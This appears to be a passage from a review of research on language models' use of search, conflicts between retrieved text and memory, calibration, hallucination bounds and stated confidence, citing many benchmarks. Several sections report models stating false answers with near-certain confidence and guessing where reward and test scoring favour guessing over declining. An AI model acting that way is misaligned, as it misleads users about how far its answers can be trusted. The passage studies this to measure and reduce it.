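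Very small models can't use search results well enough to give up-to-date answers. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes models trained to search from pretraining onwards. As these models grew from 400 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their accuracy with search rose from 35% to 43% on questions with permanent answers but stayed at 9% on questions whose answers change quickly.

In the Qwen3 family, the gain from search tripled between 8 and 32 billion parameters but didn't grow further at 235 billion, possibly in part because the largest model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 22 billion parameters per token. The newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 gained almost twice as much as the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models, so better training can matter more than size. A small model may be enough for simple lookups. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss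 scored 95.4% with 20 billion parameters and 92.4% with 120 billion.

Larger models have been little better at judging sources. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, wrote about them in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction, and told models to ignore untrustworthy documents. Gemma 3 did only slightly better with 27 billion parameters than with 4 billion, and on contradictory sources, Llama 3 arguably did worse with 70 billion than with 8 billion. Reasoning models did better, but when the only relevant document was unreliable, every model repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time. When asked directly, all of them could say which sources were more trustworthy.

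Prompting a model to apply that knowledge sometimes works. Hu and colleagues had models assess each document before answering. When false claims were included, this raised Qwen3.8's accuracy from 43% to 59% but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 35% to 20%. *SealQA* (2025) reports that giving models extra computation to reason at answering time often brought no reliable gain.

### When a document contradicts memory

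Search is useful only if the model gives up its old answer when it finds a better one. In one large comparison, larger models did this less readily. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted their memorized answers, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asked them for the fact in question. The rank correlation between model size and keeping the memorized answer was 0.53, where 1 would mean that a larger model always kept it more often than a smaller one.

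Part of this correlation arises because small models can't answer from memory with facts they never learned. It was 0.81 for questions about who wrote a book, none of which the smallest models could answer from memory, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models had learned. Rewording the question changed one model's reliance on memory by 95 points, far more than size did. Keeping the memorized answer was also correct here, since the supplied statements were false. All 31 models were more likely to follow the false statement when it was supported by a short, fluent passage, which looks more like a real search result.

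Models are also less likely to follow a text that contradicts a well-known fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that the odds of a model following the contradicting text fell by 31% to 40% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the fact's popularity. A document naming a new chief executive should therefore be more likely to change a model's answer if the firm is obscure than if it is famous.

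A reproducibility study, Dey, Ounis and colleagues' *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), tested whether updating from a supplied text improves with size. Two earlier benchmarks had disagreed about whether changeable facts are easier to update than permanent ones. MuLan asks a model to imagine one altered fact and complete a sentence accordingly. DynamicQA supplies an altered Wikipedia passage. The researchers ran both on three sizes of Gemma 3, with these results for changeable facts:

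| Measure | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan: answers that exactly match the altered fact | 68.7% | 47.4% | 43.7% |
| DynamicQA: answers that switch to match the passage | 55.6% | 54.2% | 59.5% |
| DynamicQA: shift in the model's output probabilities | 9.7 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

The first measure falls as model size increases, the second dips and then rises, and the third peaks at the middle size. MuLan tests each model only on facts that the model already answers confidently, so the questions differ across the three sizes. DynamicQA has a different weakness: it identifies changeable facts by counting Wikipedia edits, and more than half of the facts it selected had only two edits. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether supplied text reliably resolves such conflicts.

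Walters and colleagues examined the layers of three open models to see how an outdated answer can persist despite newer evidence. Each prompt listed a footballer's former club as his current one and then included a Wikipedia page naming the new club. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered incorrectly, it favored the new club partway through the upper layers but switched to the old one in the last few. The page had strengthened the new answer without weakening the old one enough. In a separate test on failed searches, repeating the full question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 errors.

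## Calibration of the probabilities learned in pretraining

Models can still give wrong answers after retraining or with search, so users also need to know how much to trust each answer. A base model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and pretraining pushes these probabilities towards calibration. How well calibrated they become depends on the kind of question and the length of the answer, and often very little on the size of the model.

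### Why log loss rewards calibration

Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 nats. With 60% confidence, the loss would be 0.673 nats, the lowest possible for those answers. In general, if a share c of the answers are right and the confidence is q, the average loss is −c ln q − (1 − c) ln(1 − q). The slope of this loss in q is (q − c)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals c.

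*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain after training. But the improvement gets small as a model approaches calibration. In this example, ten points of overconfidence adds 0.023 nats to the loss, while one point adds only 0.0002.

Log loss also rewards something else. For all predictions made with confidence q, of which a share c come true, the average loss splits into two parts:

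loss = [c ln(c/q) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − q))] + [−c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)]

The first bracket is the loss due to miscalibration, which is zero when q equals c and positive otherwise. The second bracket depends only on c. It is 0.69 when c is one half and approaches zero as c approaches 0 or 1, so it is low when the predictions separate likely events from unlikely ones. The total loss is the sum of the two brackets, averaged over all predictions.

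Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated but not useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, that forecaster is A in this table:

| Forecaster | Forecast | How often it then rains | Miscalibration part | Uninformativeness part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
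| A | 30% every day | 30% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| B | 10% on half of days, 50% on the rest | 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| C | 3% on three quarters of days, 97% on the rest | 10% and 90% | 0.053 | 0.325 | 0.378 |

B has a lower loss than A entirely because B's forecasts are more informative. C has the lowest loss but is the only miscalibrated forecaster, with an ECE of 0.07. A language model's loss can likewise fall while its calibration stays the same or even gets worse.

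A falling loss limits how bad calibration can be. If the floor in the Chinchilla formula is the true unpredictability of text, the part of the loss caused by miscalibration can't exceed the amount by which the total loss is above that floor. That excess is 0.16 nats for Chinchilla and 0.07 for a model with ten times the parameters and data. By a standard inequality, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the most likely next token is then at most 28 percentage points for Chinchilla and 19 for the larger model. These limits are too loose to show whether calibration improves, and they apply only to text like the training data.

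### Image classifiers and multiple-choice questions

Guo and colleagues also trained their image classifiers on log loss, but the larger ones were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers mostly care about the error rate, so they often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise. By then the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, and becoming more confident keeps lowering the training loss, even though the added confidence is unjustified on new images. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

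Size doesn't have to make image classifiers overconfident either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer classifiers were often better calibrated than older ones.

Early results for language models were also discouraging. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that models such as T5 answered questions well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Calibration improved when the researchers phrased each candidate answer in several ways.

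Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got better results by showing each question with lettered options and using the probabilities the model gave to the letters. Their four base models ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters and were all trained on 850 billion tokens, so this was a fairly clean comparison of sizes. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. A few worked examples in the prompt also helped.

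Lettered options matter because a model otherwise splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". With lettered options, each answer is a single token. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" still made accuracy and calibration worse, because the models, including the largest, chose it too rarely. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between the largest model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

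They also had models answer a question, then read their own answer and give the probability that it was true. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question further improved its judgments of short answers.

In another experiment, they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The table gives results for the largest model. Discrimination is the share of pairs ranked correctly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

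| Test questions | Discrimination, trained on trivia only | Brier score | Discrimination, trained on all four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well by whether it could solve them, but the probabilities it gave for solving them were far off. On the passages, it predicted failure almost everywhere, so its predictions were worse than always saying 50%. Larger models generally did better on unfamiliar tasks, but even the largest needed examples from a task to be well calibrated on it.

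### Calibration over meanings

Most questions people ask have no lettered options. To measure confidence in free answers, Nakkiran and colleagues had a model answer each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. On non-mathematical questions, a second language model did the grouping. The researchers took the largest group's answer as the model's prediction and that group's share of the 50 answers as its confidence. If 35 answers meant Paris, the model predicted Paris with 70% confidence. They then compared this confidence with accuracy in the usual way.

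It isn't obvious that pretraining should produce this kind of calibration, because it scores tokens and not meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it in three steps:

1. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence would lower its loss. One such adjustment is to make the top answer less likely whenever the model's confidence in it is 70%.
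2. They assume that pretraining already makes any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.
3. They show that an adjustment is easy to represent if the model can tell, at each point in its answer, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. To make Paris less likely as an answer, a model has to change the probability of its first token, so it needs to know where each possible opening leads.

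The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can anticipate its own answer from the question alone. This should be the case for trivia and for mathematics problems that the model answers immediately. Calibration should fail when the model reasons step by step, because it can't anticipate the result of a long calculation. The theory also doesn't predict calibration after post-training that rewards good answers instead of minimizing log loss.

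The second step is an assumption, and the proof of the third shows only that the adjustment is possible, not that training makes it. The evidence for the theory is therefore mostly experimental. More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer to a problem was almost always right, but many of their 50 attempts at it gave other answers. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

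In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each Qwen2.5 model to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Answers were hardest to predict when models reasoned first, and when the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered in full sentences.

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which served as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't disclose training details. Even most models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. When a small model hasn't learned an answer, its 50 attempts give many different answers, so its confidence is as low as its accuracy. A larger model more often concentrates its attempts on the right answer, which makes its predictions more informative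 but no better calibrated.

This doesn't contradict the improvement Kadavath and colleagues found on multiple choice, because the two studies measured different probabilities. The probability a model gives the letter B reflects what it knows only if it has learned to connect letters with answer options, and small models may be worse at this. That would also explain why examples in the prompt improved calibration. Neither team tested this explanation directly. On free answers, small models were already so well calibrated that larger ones had little room to improve.

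However, a model can be well calibrated on a set of questions as a whole but overconfident on the rare ones, because underconfidence on common questions can cancel this out in the average. The theory predicts calibration on each group separately only if the model can easily tell the groups apart. Pretraining also calibrates a model to text rather than to the world, so even a perfectly calibrated model can favor an outdated answer that most pages still give. For a similar reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on questions about popular misconceptions.

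### Long texts

Answers of a word or a sentence leave little room for errors to accumulate. Cao and colleagues studied longer texts with a measure called entropy calibration. It compares a model's log loss on human text with its entropy, which is the same average over text that the model writes itself. A model is entropy-calibrated if

entropy = log loss

Entropy is how unpredictable the model's own text is to the model. The text tends to become incoherent if entropy is too high, and repetitive or copied from the training data if it is too low.

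Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models, ranging from about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while entropy on the models' own text kept rising.

This happens because pretraining scores a model only on how it continues human text. When the model writes, it continues its own text, including any odd token it has produced, and one odd token makes others more likely. If each token had a 0.1% chance of permanently derailing the text, 63% of texts would be derailed within 1,000 tokens.

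In a simplified model, Cao and colleagues assume that a text derails when the model produces a token it saw only once in training. The risk then falls with more data at the same rate as the singleton mass, which is very slow for prose. Measurements on real models roughly agree. Calibration error fell with model size as a power law, with an exponent of around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did somewhat better than Llama 2 and Pythia:

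| Text and models | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the scale | Scale needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, overall | −0.05 | 11% | 1 million times |
| Prose, newer families | −0.13 | 26% | 200 times |
| Code, overall | −0.3 | 50% | 10 times |
| Code, newer families | −0.35 | 55% | 7 times |

If developers increase data in proportion to model size, the last column also gives the required increase in data. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, developers would need 1.4 million trillion tokens to halve the error on prose at the overall rate, or 280 trillion at the newer families' rate. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 15 trillion.

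The difference between old and new families suggests that size isn't the only influence. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but most of them don't publish enough detail to check this. The link between heavy tails and slow improvement is also tentative because it is based on only three kinds of text.

Developers can already get long, coherent texts from these models by excluding unlikely tokens or lowering the temperature. In the tests, lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the log loss, so the models covered less of the variety in human writing. The temperature that removed the calibration error was about the same for small and large models. Cao and colleagues prove that the error can be corrected without raising the log loss if another model can predict how much entropy will follow each candidate token. Their procedure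 is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

### Facts that appear once

Calibration doesn't prevent false statements, and under some conditions it makes them unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala prove this for a base model that writes statements without a prompt. Its training documents contain no falsehoods and at most one fact each. The argument has four premises:

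1. The facts are arbitrary. Nobody can work out what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday from other facts, so after training, all the statements of this kind that the model hasn't seen are equally likely to be true.
2. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
3. The training data are incomplete. Some of the facts in new documents won't be in the training data, and their share is close to the singleton mass, the share of training facts that occur exactly once.
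4. The model is calibrated, in the sense that statements it writes with a given probability appear in real text with that probability on average.

Suppose 20% of the facts in new documents are missing from the training data. A calibrated model must then assign about 20% of its probability to statements absent from that data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly 20% of the statements it generates are false.

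The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton mass − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With 10 million documents, half of the facts occurring once and a billion false statements for each true one, a perfectly calibrated model writes falsehoods at least 49.8% of the time. The third term matters when there are few wrong alternatives, as with a birthday, which has only 364. The term is then 0.82, which leaves no guaranteed minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a different argument that covers birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

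The bound does not depend on model size. A larger model may fit the text better, but if it is calibrated, it still can't go below the bound. More data lowers the bound only as fast as the singleton mass falls.

The bound doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic, where rules determine the answer, or mistakes about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications are mentioned in several places, so they suggest invented references may come from limited model capacity instead. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall references better.

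*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that occurred only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the formula allows.

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that such a model fails at the task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of real text. Their version of the argument also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer. Kalai and Vempala likewise don't consider hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though it makes calibration somewhat worse.

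Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the first two premises but drop the requirement that the model be calibrated. They prove that a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate. To avoid this, a model has to stop making new statements about arbitrary facts.

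The conflict between calibration and abstention is also limited, because the theorem concerns how often a model writes each statement, not how confident it is in an answer. A model asked for the birthday of someone it has never read about might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its confidence in any one date is then 0.3%, which is accurate and gives an assistant good reason to decline. The model gives a false answer when it picks a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

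## Stated confidence and abstention after post-training

Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of minimizing log loss, so it removes the pressure that keeps a base model calibrated. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards they matched much less closely. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's charts to illustrate the difference between base and post-trained models. The charts cover one old model and one question format, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in current assistants.

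### Why rewards raise confidence

Suppose a calibrated base model assigns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% to a question's three options. If it picks an option at random according to these probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%, of the time. If it always picks the first option, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the first option's probability towards 100%. The model then answers correctly more often but is overconfident, because the first option is still right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its base version, so the shift is often partial.

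Human ratings can have a similar effect on wording. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train reward models to imitate the raters, so these models also tend to score confident, fluent answers higher. A plausible made-up answer can then earn more reward than saying "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues add a third cause, the scoring of the tests that developers compete on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess can only help. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

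They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

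For example, a model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −44 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −260 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. A well-calibrated model can then do well at every threshold, and developers don't have to agree on a single penalty for wrong answers. They doubt that separate hallucination tests would be enough while the main tests still reward guessing.

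Their argument shows that the incentive exists, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure its effect. Developers can also reward abstention in post-training regardless of how public tests score it, and some appear to have done so.

### Three ways to read an assistant's confidence

The simplest way to learn an assistant's confidence is to ask for a number along with the answer, which works in any chat window. Another is to use token probabilities, either those of the answer itself or the probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer, but many commercial services don't reveal these. A third is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, which multiplies the compute needed.

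These methods can give very different results for the same model. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten methods on 11 models. The table shows averages across models for five of the methods on science questions (SciQ) and general factual questions (PopQA), with ECE in percentage points:

| Source of confidence | ECE, SciQ | Discrimination, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | Discrimination, PopQA |
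|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 15 | 0.64 | 61 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 8 | 0.68 | 39 | 0.84 |
| Probability of "true" | 15 | 0.73 | 33 | 0.80 |
| Classifier that reads internal activity before the answer | 6 | 0.68 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Score based on attention patterns | 2 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.61 |

On PopQA, stated numbers had by far the worst calibration of these five confidence measures, and token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated numbers did. The token probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that the stated numbers didn't convey. The attention score had the lowest ECE on both sets of questions but was little better than chance at identifying errors. Xia and colleagues left out agreement among samples because their new tests already compare several answers to the same question.

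In those tests, a model's confidence also hardly changed when it gave different answers to the same question, even though usually at most one of them could be right. The classifier in the table reads the model's activity before the answer exists, so its estimate can't depend on which answer the model gives. It can still score well on discrimination by identifying hard questions. In a simulation, an estimator given only each question's difficulty had an ECE of 1 point and a discrimination of 0.83. Such an estimate can help a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

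### A model that always says 90%

Suppose an assistant says it is 90% confident in every answer. If half of its answers are right, its ECE is 40 points. If a larger version is right 85% of the time and still always says 90%, its ECE is 5 points. That is a large improvement in calibration by the usual measure, but both versions have a discrimination of 0.5 because their stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If a third version is right 98% of the time and also always says 90%, its ECE rises to 8 points because it is underconfident.

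Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests, with little change across sizes. Shen concludes that calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more appropriately.

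The Qwen2.5 family shows the pattern on ARC-Challenge:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE in points | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 49.7 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 21.0 | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 22.9 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 2.3 | 0.66 |

Discrimination improved somewhat in this family, but far less than you would expect from the ECE. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model got 89.2% of these questions right, but its discrimination was only 0.51. Across all models and both tests, discrimination ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

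In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right answer was the first option in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have had a perfect score. Shuffling the options reduced the score for always choosing A to 24.8%.

It is easy to correct the level of a model's confidence afterwards. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses questions with known answers to fit two numbers, a and b, and replaces a confidence c with

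σ(a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b)

where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With 200 such questions, the smallest Qwen model's ECE on ARC-Challenge fell from 49.7 points to 2.2. The corrected model in effect reports about 34% for nearly everything. Its discrimination is exactly what it was before, because the formula keeps all the answers in the same order.

A simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides ln(c/(1 − c)) by a single number without adding a constant b. It can lower a confidence of 90% towards 50% but not below 50%, so it can't calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident and usually wrong. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the ECE on ARC-Challenge was 68.7 points before correction, 26.2 after temperature scaling and 3.0 after Platt scaling.

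Shen also tested whether the corrected confidence could be used to decide which answers to pass to a person. The rule had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 20% on the answers the model kept. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test met this standard, and none met a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions provide weak statistical evidence. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model qualified on ARC-Challenge while keeping 99.8% of its answers, so it passed because of its overall accuracy rather than any ability to recognize its errors. On TruthfulQA, it kept 43.6% of its answers and was wrong on 14.2% of those, compared with 21.5% of all its answers, so its confidence helped somewhat to filter out errors.

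Corrections also don't carry over well to other subjects. Shen tested five models on TruthfulQA using confidence thresholds that had met the 20% limit on ARC-Challenge, and all five exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

### Why studies of model size disagree

Several other 2026 studies compared confidence across model sizes and reached different conclusions. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 12 models and found that reliability generally improved with size. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement with size on questions about medical images. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) found that confidence estimates got worse with size when accuracy was equal. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran,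 Decker and Runkler, 2026) found that larger models had no advantage in judging their own answers.

| Study | Task | Confidence measure | Sizes | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Short facts, medical exams, competition mathematics | Stated number | 12 models, some of undisclosed size | Generally better |
| Byun and colleagues | Medical images | Agreement among 20 answers | 2 to 38 billion | Calibration better in 8 comparisons, worse in 7 |
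| Hager and colleagues | Hard science and mathematics questions | Classifier trained on internal activity | 8 to 14 billion, 3 models | Worse at equal accuracy |
| Kapikiran and colleagues | General, academic and medical questions | Model's judgment of its own answers | 3 billion to GPT-4.1 (undisclosed), 5 models | More accurate, but no better discrimination |
| Shen | School science, common misconceptions | Stated number | 0.5 to 14 billion | Lower ECE, weak discrimination |
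| Xia and colleagues | Factual questions | Ten methods | 7 to 123 billion | Mild and inconsistent gains |

Higher accuracy can explain much of the improvement that Wu and colleagues found. On SimpleQA, the three Mistral models (Small, Medium and Large) answered 10.9%, 20.2% and 28.7% of the questions correctly, with ECEs of 82.6, 68.8 and 64.2 points. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That would be about 94%, 89% and 93% for these models, so the largest was about as confident as the smallest.

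The ranking measure also depends on accuracy. It averages the error rate as a user accepts more and more of a model's answers, starting with the most confident. If confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, this average equals the overall error rate. On SimpleQA, Mistral Small scored 0.89 with an error rate of 0.89, while Mistral Large scored 0.68 with an error rate of 0.71. The larger model's better score therefore comes almost entirely from answering more questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1's confidence ranked its answers better, with a score of 0.60 against an error rate of 0.70.

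Medical images gave a different result partly because the confidence measure was different. Agreement among answers isn't fixed near 90%, and it can rise with model size along with accuracy. For example, between the 2- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and average confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at 30 points. The larger model repeated its answers more consistently, including the wrong ones. This doesn't conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that agreement is well calibrated in base models, because Byun and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and on questions that involved interpreting images. The 15 comparisons overlap, because some cover all the questions and others cover only one type.

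Kapikiran and colleagues measured only discrimination, so higher accuracy couldn't automatically improve their result. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3. With each model's best method, GPT-4.1 had better discrimination on TruthfulQA (0.71 against 0.62), but the small model did better on academic questions (0.72 against 0.62) and medical ones (0.74 against 0.67). Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results inflates both models' scores. The small model may also have had an easier task, because many of its errors are probably on questions far beyond its knowledge, which are easy to flag. A stronger model gets those questions right, so its remaining errors are subtler.

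Hager and colleagues sensibly held accuracy equal to remove its influence, but their test of the effect of model size is weak. They kept only the 780 questions that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong, which probably left the easiest and hardest ones. The models, Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion), came from different companies, so differences other than size could easily explain the trend. The confidence also came from separate classifiers trained on easy questions, and the trend disappeared when the classifiers were trained another way.

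None of these studies isolates the effect of size as well as the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger base models were better at judging their own answers. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that some of this advantage survives post-training. But a fall in ECE alone is not evidence that it does, and the same caveat applies to Rabanser and colleagues' finding that larger models were generally better calibrated as agents.

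### The cost of extreme confidence

ECE also misses how a model distributes its confidence. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed a score called BAS, which applies the penalty of t/(1 − t) at every threshold from 0 to 1 and averages the results. A model that states a confidence of s answers whenever the threshold is below s and declines otherwise. A right answer then earns s, and a wrong one earns

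s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 50% stated confidence, 1.4 at 90% and 3.6 at 99%. If a model states confidence s and its true chance of being right is p, its average score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. A model that always declines to answer scores 0.

All 12 models scored below 0 on SimpleQA. Averaged across thresholds from 0 to 1, a user would have done better ignoring these models than acting on their stated confidence. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE, 68.1 and 68.8 points, but scored −2.97 and −1.26. Llama stated close to 100% confidence in more of its wrong answers.

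Changing how the question was asked affected scores more than most differences between models did. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, Llama 3.3's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with almost no change in accuracy. Having to name alternatives may make it harder to give one answer nearly all the probability. Byun and colleagues also found that asking for several candidates improved stated confidence on medical images, while most of the other prompts they tried did not.

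Training matters too. The open model gpt-oss-120b got 12.0% of the SimpleQA questions right, compared with 19.4% for Llama 3.3, but scored −0.66. It was still badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 58.5 points.

### Guessing and declining on AA-Omniscience

A user may care less about an assistant's exact confidence than about whether it declines when it doesn't know. The company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original test in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, dates from October 2026 and has three main measures:

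- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 50% and its net score is 40. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold set at 50%.

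According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test came out in November 2025, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, is therefore roughly 57%.

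Accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose size is public, as it does in other tests of factual recall. The hallucination rate doesn't follow size in the same way, as Artificial Analysis confirmed in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the current version of the benchmark, the three lowest rates are 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate below 30%, while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus were both at 48%.

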